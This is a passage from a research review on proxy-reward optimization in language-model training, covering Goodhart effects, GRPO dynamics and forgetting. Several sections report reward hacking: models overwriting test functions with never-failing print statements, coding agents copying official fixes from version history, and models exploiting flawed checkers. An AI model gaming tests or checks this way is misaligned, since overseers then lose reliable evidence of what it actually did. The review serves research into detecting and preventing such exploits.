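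Once the budget runs out, true reward levels off instead of falling if, for example, true reward and the budget used both equal the sum of the attributes. Giving up one unit of diversity then frees enough budget for one more unit of revenue, which is worth exactly as much. An optimizer that wastes nothing can keep shifting resources this way without changing the total. True reward falls when each added unit of a scored attribute is worth less or uses more of the budget than the last.

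In the sum-of-squares example, the loss is limited because negative attributes use up budget too. Suppose instead that an attribute at level s uses eˢ of a budget of 4, and that all four attributes start at 0. True reward is then 0, the highest the budget allows. Lowering the two unscored attributes to −5 lets the scored ones rise to 0.69 each, and true reward drops to −8.6. Lowering them to −10 adds less than 0.01 to the proxy score but reduces true reward to −18.6. As they are lowered further, true reward falls without limit, even though the proxy score never exceeds 1.39.

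These results assume that the optimizer pushes the proxy as high as it can. A weaker optimizer might stop while the trade is still worthwhile.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the unscored attributes at their starting values, which would stop the optimizer at the peak of 20 in the recommendation example, but this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity. If the steps are small enough and the optimizer wastes nothing, this guarantees improvement. There is no such guarantee when the optimizer might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately.

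### The same turn in reinforcement learning

Karwowski and colleagues explain the declines in their simulations with a similar argument, in which the limit is the range of possible behaviour. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so for each reward function, expected reward rises fastest in one fixed direction.

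Inside the solid, the optimizer can move straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of true reward, true reward rises as well. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may raise or lower true reward.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the directions that most increase the proxy and true reward are 60° apart. Each step taken before reaching a face raises the proxy by 1 and true reward by 0.5. If the face is perpendicular to the line midway between the two directions, each step along it raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers true reward by 0.5. If the face tilts by the same amount the other way, each step along it raises the proxy by 0.5 and true reward by 1.

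Real performance can fall even when the proxy includes everything that matters, if it gives those things the wrong weights. A policy may also reach many faces of the feasible region in turn. After each one, the proxy rises more slowly and the next stretch of optimization is more likely to lower true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. Their rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true reward. They divide the proxy reward gained per unit of movement by the rate for moving straight in the proxy's direction, and stop when this ratio drops below sin θ. For a step at an angle ψ to the proxy, the ratio is cos ψ. If cos ψ is less than sin θ, then ψ and θ add up to more than 90°, and the step could lower true reward.

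The optimizer may continue until its gains drop to 17% of the full rate when θ is 10°, but only until they drop to 87% when θ is 60°. In the two-dimensional example, the rate drops to 50% at either face, so the rule stops the optimizer at both, even though continuing along one of them would have raised true reward.

In the simulations, this cautious rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule might not prevent a decline. For a language model, both the angle and the frequencies would be hard to estimate.

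### What a response can spend

The same problem arises in employment. In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems that divide limited effort among several qualities, only some of which are scored. They prove that unscored qualities never get more effort than they would in an ideal division, and usually get less.

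For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is highest when the effort is split evenly. A model driven only by a score for one of them would put all its effort into that one, and total quality would be 29% below the maximum. But a model in training doesn't start from the even split, so this doesn't show that its performance will fall.

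Wang and Huang also say that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever its weight in the score exceeds its true weight. This isn't always true, because only relative weights matter. If a score doubles the weight of formatting and multiplies the weight of length by ten, formatting may get too little effort.

When a language model writes a response, the reader's time is limited, and so is the number of relevant things the model can say correctly. Space is often plentiful, because the model can usually write more. A proxy that rewards content without penalizing length encourages the model to use up the reader's time and run out of relevant things it can say correctly.

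In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using rubrics as the proxy. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a response should contain, such as particular facts or a safety disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other unwanted content. Three frontier models that did not see the rubrics then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate responses from before and after training.

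| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The same three judges preferred the trained model on about 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics and the original model on about 78% when they didn't, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal. Overall quality also fell when the researchers trained on science questions, but only by about 0.3 points.

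The drop in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew less. The rating scale counted errors, with one or two mistakes earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. A response almost three times as long can get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. To test whether the model had lost ability, the researchers could ask the trained model for a short answer limited to claims it is confident about.

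The overall ratings also depend on the judges' instructions, which were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the trained model improved from 0.21 to 0.32. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to content that should be present, so it may miss the same problems.

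Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' weights and the loss of quality as a correlation. Retraining with more weight on avoiding errors would test the cause better.

Rubrics can make responses shorter as well as longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained with instruction-following rubrics cut its average response from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and some content and factual criteria remained unmet. This suggests that the easiest gains come first during optimization, but not that the responses became less accurate.

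Style can also conflict with accuracy directly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that five models trained to respond more warmly had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. This can happen even when space isn't limited, since a model can sound warm by agreeing with a mistaken user. The weight changes that made the models warmer may also have affected their other abilities.

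### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can measure scored and unscored qualities of code separately, but few do. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-generated code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they aimed to improve.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, rewarding it only for passing all the tests. It learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although it was instructed not to, and this makes a fix harder for a programmer to review. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a second model's estimate of the probability that a human had written the fix. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with tests alone, and the edits stayed about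 as small as human ones.

The model therefore didn't need the rewrites to pass more tests. Its edits grew because the original reward did not favor small ones. In this respect, the model is more like the wasteful optimizer that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about than the efficient one in their example.

Code can also become harder to maintain as agents build on it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 15 models repeatedly extend their own code to meet new requirements. Complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant code grew in 75.5%. Asking for clean code made the initial code cleaner but didn't slow the deterioration. The share of stages at which the code passed its core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. Messy code may have contributed, but later stages may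 also have been harder. The study compared already trained models, so it doesn't show whether training on tests caused the mess.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that simply adding a reward for shorter running times to the reward for correctness improved their speed-sensitive score by 15% but reduced correctness by 2% to 4%, even with tests built to time programs reliably. They then designed rewards that avoided favouring fast but wrong programs, and adapted the training algorithm to noisy timings. With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program at least as fast as the median human solution for 50.4% of problems, compared with 30.7% after training on correctness alone, and its overall correctness remained stable.

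Some apparent trade-offs may be specific to one benchmark. Kadam tested a method in which models revise their code in response to a program that flags likely flaws. The method lowered accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, by up to 9.9 percentage points. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, none of the methods Kadam tested had a clear effect on correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which probably appeared in the models' training data.

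### When true performance holds up

An optimizer with spare resources can raise the score without taking any away from unscored qualities. More capable models may have more to spare. Kadam found that, among 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, though not more efficient code. The models also differ in their training, so capability may not fully explain this result.

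Qualities can also support each other, as when clearer code is easier to get right. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small models with and without a reward for code quality. The quality reward improved measured quality in all three:

| Model | Correctness without quality reward | Correctness with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.567 | 0.690 |
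| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Human reviewers who didn't know which version of the Qwen model had written the code preferred the version trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. The loss in the smallest model is consistent with it having less capacity to spare, but the comparison covers only three models, from different families, so it can't establish that size was the cause.

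A proxy that covers everything that matters also prevents the fall, provided its weights are right. Suppose the proxy in the recommendation example includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement three times the weight of diversity and well-being. True reward still peaks at 20, then declines and settles at 17.9 instead of 14.1.

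## Replacing the task with an exploit

A model that shifts effort toward the qualities a proxy scores still does the task, though it does some parts worse. A model that uses an exploit gets the score without doing the task at all. If exploits take over during reinforcement learning, the reward no longer reinforces doing the task.

### How exploits crowd out honest attempts

Many developers train reasoning and coding models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a checker scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

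Suppose half the attempts use an exploit that always scores 1, and the other half are honest attempts that succeed 40% of the time. The average score is 0.7, so each exploit has an advantage of +0.3. An honest success also gets +0.3, but an honest failure gets −0.7, so honest attempts average −0.3. Training therefore shifts probability from honest attempts to the exploit.

| Share of exploits | Average score | Advantage of a success | Average advantage of honest attempts | Attempts that truly solve the problem | Groups of 8 with identical scores |
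|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0 | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.46 | +0.54 | −0.06 | 36% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 20% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.54 | 4% | 61% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | none left | 0% | 100% |

The exploit's advantage over the average honest attempt always equals the honest failure rate, 0.6 here. A model that solves 95% of problems honestly gains only 0.05 by exploiting, while one that solves 5% gains 0.95.

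True performance is the share of honest attempts multiplied by their success rate. While exploits are rare, training mostly raises the success rate, so true performance improves. Later, exploits replace honest attempts faster than the success rate rises, and true performance falls.

Once every attempt uses the exploit, all scores are equal and every advantage is zero. The model doesn't immediately lose its skill at the intended task, but the reward no longer maintains that skill, so the score won't change if other updates damage it.

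Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies rare successes. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If the model can't solve a problem honestly, one lucky exploit can therefore have a large effect.

### When the signal runs out

A checker can also stop providing a useful training signal even when the model isn't cheating. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The true reward was how well the model's stated reasons matched the features of the request that decided the outcome, which a program can compute exactly.

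One checker rewarded only the correct verdict. The model already got that right almost every time, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal. With so little signal, true reward plateaued, going from 0.731 to 0.714, a change smaller than the standard error.

Another checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the verdict. It never penalized extra features, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The proxy score reached 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, true reward ended at 0.639. The explanations' word count did not rise, so a length check would have missed the problem.

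The size of this effect is uncertain. In the original experiment, models trained on the padded proxy ended 0.218 below models trained on the exact reward. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and in seven of them it exceeded two standard errors. These gaps are measured against models trained on the exact reward, so they don't all imply a fall from the starting point.

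### Which exploits cause a fall

An exploit lowers true performance if the behaviour that comes with it interferes with the task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using long decimal sums and deliberately flawed checkers. One checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, so true accuracy rose and then levelled off. Another checker accepted any response containing "python". The models began to write Python-like code and make up its output, and true accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

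The researchers then tried many other trigger phrases and, for each, calculated the average advantage an accurate checker would have given responses containing it. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average tended to produce a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average usually became rarer. This agrees with the covariance rule, since true reward falls when the proxy favours responses that are worse than average.

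The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the results. When a checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, accuracy levelled off. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side gave worse results, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the model toward systematic over- or underestimates.

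Some exploits merely stop progress. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy on two reasoning tasks rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

### Capability can help or hurt

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in simulated environments. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and true reward sometimes dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. Tests on weaker agents would have given little warning of such a drop.

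In group-relative training, a more capable model is better at finding and carrying out exploits, but it also more often succeeds without them, which reduces the advantage of exploiting.

The additional runs by Arunkumar and colleagues illustrate the first effect. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, started with a true reward of 0.672, the padding proxy did no measurable damage. After more initial training had raised the starting reward to 0.764, the same proxy left the model's true reward 0.087 below that of its counterpart trained on the exact reward.

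Wu and Tang (2026) provide evidence of the second in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems, and allowed them to overwrite the function that tested their code. The models tried this from the first training steps but failed, because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that could never fail, and this soon dominated training.

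With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to exploiting, while the weaker Llama model still returned to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many honest successes could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner exploits took over. Exploits therefore seem to take over partly because honest reward is scarce.

The training setup also affects when exploits take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems and records when exploits first made up half of all attempts. A higher initial rate of exploiting did not always lead to an earlier takeover. Exploits took over sooner when the model made more attempts per problem, presumably because it was more likely to stumble on one. An exploit with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2%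 chance in 64.

Presenting the problems from easy to hard also made exploiting worse. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to search for safer orderings, and the orderings it found let training continue almost twice as long before exploits took over. Honest performance also improved.

Models don't always learn exploits quickly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that exploits were harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning. On about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. Wu and Tang offered their models the same loophole on every problem, which should make it much easier to learn.

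Developers also encounter exploits they did not plant. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that retrieved the official fix from a project's version history or copied the required code from another folder. The agents did this both during training and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, so a rising benchmark score can partly reflect an exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports exploits that its developers had not seen during training and that their cleanup procedures did not cover.

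### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark. The proxy put the counts of citations, legal jargon and words on a common scale, then weighted them 1, 0.7 and 0.3. It did not check whether the model answered correctly, or at all. The paper then tested the model on 320 questions that were not in the training data.

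| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a valid final answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points because the model mostly stopped giving valid answers. We can infer little about its legal knowledge from this drop. Its accuracy was no better than a coin toss to begin with, and its final accuracy of 65.7% on the questions it answered is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but by the end the model answered only five.

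Besides strategic abstention, the paper gives a simpler possible explanation. The proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, while the software cut off every response at 256 tokens. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training. The instructions called for the answer at the end, so the model may have run out of space before reaching it. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it answers when it has more space.

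The paper also proves that never answering is optimal under this proxy, but an equally long and ornate response that ends with an answer would earn the same score. The proof therefore shows only why the proxy doesn't discourage abstention, while the length limit explains why the model would abstain rather than answer.

The true-reward score used during training hid much of the damage. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. Random guessing and not answering both average zero, so the score barely changes when a model switches from one to the other. On the 320 test questions, it would have been about 0.10 before training and 0.035 afterward.

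### Why KL gave no alarm

Accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between the checkpoints at steps 15 and 45, within the first tenth of training. Over the same steps, the logged KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. These values look very small next to those at which Gao and colleagues saw gold reward peak.

The paper doesn't specify whether its KL figures are averages per token or totals per response. If they are totals, and KL was similar on the test questions, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 percentage points between steps 15 and 45. This limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, under which the probability of any outcome can differ between two policies by at most √(KL/2). The observed drop was 17 points, so at least half of it would have to be sampling noise, which is possible with only 84 questions and one sampled response to each.

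The KL is more plausibly an average per token, which is how training software commonly logs it. Responses of 136 to 256 tokens would then give a total KL of about 1.0 to 1.9 nats at step 45, comparable to best-of-n with 6 to 17 samples.

Even on this reading, the policy hadn't moved far, but a small shift can be enough to destroy accuracy. Before training, 10% of responses lacked a valid answer. A policy that produced only such responses would have zero accuracy and could be just 2.3 nats from the original. Raising the share of these responses to the 89% seen after training could take as little as 1.7 nats.

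A fixed KL threshold is therefore a poor way to detect failures that are already fairly common in the original model. Rapid growth in KL isn't a reliable sign either. KL grew almost eightfold between steps 15 and 45, but it starts at zero in every run and also grows when training goes well. Tracking how many responses contained a valid answer would have been easy and much more informative.

### Is the skill lost or merely unused?

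Wu and Tang compared models that could overwrite the tests during training with models that could not. Their experiment gives some of the best evidence on this question because they closed that loophole before measuring accuracy. They tested the models on LeetCode and on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of generally simpler programming problems that were not part of the training.

| Model and training | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
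|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, tests could be overwritten | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, tests protected | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests could be overwritten | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests protected | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The exploiting models failed almost completely on LeetCode but kept most of their performance on the other two benchmarks, so they could clearly still program. The LeetCode result may largely reflect a tendency not to attempt real solutions to problems that look like the training problems, though the smaller losses on the other benchmarks suggest some broader loss of programming ability.

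Part of the LeetCode gap may also be skill the exploiting models never acquired. Wu and Tang compared them with honestly trained models, not with the original models. They also allowed only one attempt per problem, so an ability a model rarely shows would look the same as one it lacks.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found a similar failure in mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt as a hint. It learned to copy the hint, then failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Copying a wrong hint shows that the model relies on hints, but it may still be able to solve the problem. Failing without any hint is stronger evidence that it can't, though the model might never have been able to solve those problems.

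Cheating and real skill can also coexist. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tested a model on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Adjusting the model's internal activations reduced cheating from 27% to 3% of attempts. The model solved 75% of the corresponding ordinary problems before the adjustment and 77% after. It had not gone through a takeover like the one in Wu and Tang's experiment, so the result doesn't show that skills survive one.

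A stronger test would be to close the loophole after the exploit has replaced the task, continue training, and check whether performance on the real task recovers faster than the original model first learned it.

### When checkable answers raise real ability

Training on answers that a program can check often works very well. With an accurate checker, Egashira and colleagues' models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with an exact reward, which raised its true reward from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on access rules it had never seen. They credit this kind of training with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

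The most important difference is how easily the model can earn the reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observes that in mathematics, matching the correct final answer is very close to the real goal and leaves almost nothing to exploit. Coding has more to exploit, particularly when an agent can edit the tests or look up the solution.

Wrongly rejecting good answers usually does less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. Random errors also mainly delayed learning in these experiments. Random errors did more harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' work, where an error rate of 15% for each cited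 feature affected about 80% of all scores and left true reward below its starting value.

A flawed checker can still be useful if it ranks attempts correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues trained one model with an outdated copy of the access rules, which gave scores well below the true reward. The model still improved about as much as with the exact reward, because group-relative training depends on the differences between scores within each group, not their overall level.

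Occasional accurate checks can help too. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker every ten steps, it largely restored progress in runs that would otherwise have levelled off. It only slowed the decline in runs that would have collapsed. Preventing collapse took an accurate check every two steps. The models usually kept the trigger phrase but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then gave every response the same score, so only the accurate checker affected learning.

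Human examples can correct this in a similar way. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues had a model write both a program and the tests used to score it, while separate tests measured true accuracy. When trained on its own tests, the model quickly learned to exploit them. Adding a reward for resembling human solutions brought true accuracy close to that of a model trained on the separate tests, even though 10% of the human examples contained exploits. Exploitation rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to nearly zero.

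## Overwriting abilities in shared weights, and the size of the alignment tax

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, even if the reward for the new task is perfectly accurate. A language model uses the same weights to translate, do arithmetic and refuse dangerous requests, so an update that improves its refusals may also worsen its arithmetic. Researchers call this interference, and they call the resulting loss of earlier abilities forgetting. They call the loss of general ability an alignment tax when the new training teaches a model to meet human preferences or safety requirements.

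### Why the damage outgrows the benefit

Let θ be the model's weights, δ the change that new training makes to them, and L the loss (a measure of error) on an old task. For small changes,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and the Hessian matrix H gives its curvature. At the best weights for the old task the slope is zero, so changing the weights by δ raises that task's loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage. The direction matters too, because the weights can move a long way with almost no damage in directions where the old task's loss is flat.

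The benefit of the new training usually grows more and more slowly, since a model that already refuses every dangerous request can't improve further at refusing them. Suppose moving the weights a distance d brings a benefit of 1 − e^(−d) and does damage of 0.05d².

| Distance d | Benefit | Damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 1.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
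| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.25 | −0.26 |

Net value peaks near d = 1.75, where a further small step adds as much damage as benefit. Between d = 3 and d = 5, the benefit grows by only 0.04 while the damage grows by 0.80. A developer who tracked only the new task would see performance improve throughout.

Real models are rarely at the best possible weights for every old task, so the slope term gᵀδ also matters. If the new training happens to move the weights in a direction that lowers an old task's loss, performance on that task improves until the curvature term outweighs the slope term. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. During preference training, the model got better at common-sense questions and then worse, while its reading comprehension and translation declined throughout.

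### Avoidable interference or limited capacity

A model may forget old tasks because it lacks the capacity to do both the old and the new tasks well. Or there may be a setting of its weights that does both well, but training did not reach it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a small simulation in *Retaining by Doing*. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate bell curves, then trained a policy to cover the new one. A policy made of a single bell curve couldn't cover both, and learning the new task reduced its overlap with the old curve by 0.64 or 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the training objective. A policy made of two bell curves could cover both. Its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.12 under one objective and by almost nothing under the other.

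To find out whether a real model has room, researchers can try to train it in a way that avoids the damage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this by removing the slope term. They take small sets of general examples and compute the gradient of the loss on each set. They then subtract from every safety update the part that lies along those gradients:

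g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where g is now the safety gradient and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the general gradients. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only general gradient points along the first axis, the projected gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the general loss unchanged to first order and still reduces the safety loss at 80% of the full rate. The curvature term remains, so Sun and colleagues recompute the general gradients every few steps.

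In a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary supervised safety training raised the score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 38 to 87. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 22.6 to 17.2. With projection, the model reached 85 on StrongReject and 23.8 on IFEval. Even this very small model therefore had enough capacity to learn the safety training without getting worse at following instructions, so the drop under the ordinary method was avoidable.

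Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that they usually did. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions and found the same trade-off between new and old abilities at every size. If capacity had been the main constraint, the largest model should have kept more of its old abilities for the same gain in new ones. None of these studies demonstrates a capacity limit in a language model, though one might still appear after far more training.

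### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

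Settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning could match that improvement only with a loss of old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

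Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. Their supervised training used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows their results as changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means that other tasks improved slightly.

| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement learning |
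|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both teams attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. If training keeps its correct responses and drops the rest, the new policy is only −log 0.2 ≈ 1.6 nats from the old one, and no policy that always succeeds could be closer. A correct solution written by another model may have wording that the first model would produce only once in a billion attempts. Learning to give that exact solution every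 time would move the policy by about 21 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes a mathematical condition that neural networks don't generally satisfy, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will follow it.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which supervised training does not. To check whether this affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tested an on-policy method that ignores wrong answers and an off-policy method that uses them. The on-policy method caused about as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning, and the off-policy one behaved like supervised training. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained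 Llama models on instruction following.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose an empirical law that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If this holds, a developer could estimate the forgetting without testing every old ability.

The strongest evidence comes from a toy network with three layers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on small samples of two tasks, telling even handwritten digits from odd ones and recognizing items of clothing, then continued training it on the digit task alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many policies were equally accurate. Across about 500 runs for each training method, a quadratic function of KL accounted for 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot of the clothing task. For the language models,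 the figure was 71%, and they attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

In the toy network, the closest policy that gets every answer right could also be calculated, and supervised training on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. The policy a model ends up with therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it.

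Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. One measure, a rough stand-in for δᵀHδ, counted changes more heavily if they affected the old task, but it accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. The quadratic formula explains why damage can accelerate, but it is unlikely to estimate the damage accurately after a large change.

Chen and colleagues report that the KL law did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger KL correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it often correlated with less forgetting of instruction following. Each correlation is based on only six data points.

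One result from Chen and colleagues fits the theory especially poorly. They collected a model's own correct answers once, before training, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. These answers are a sample from the closest policy that always succeeds, so under the theory the model should have forgotten little. But it forgot far more than it did under reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the problem. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample teaches the model those particular answers instead of the policy they came from.

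Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities. They mention limited capacity and interference between internal representations as possible reasons. They also don't know whether the law holds for the largest models.

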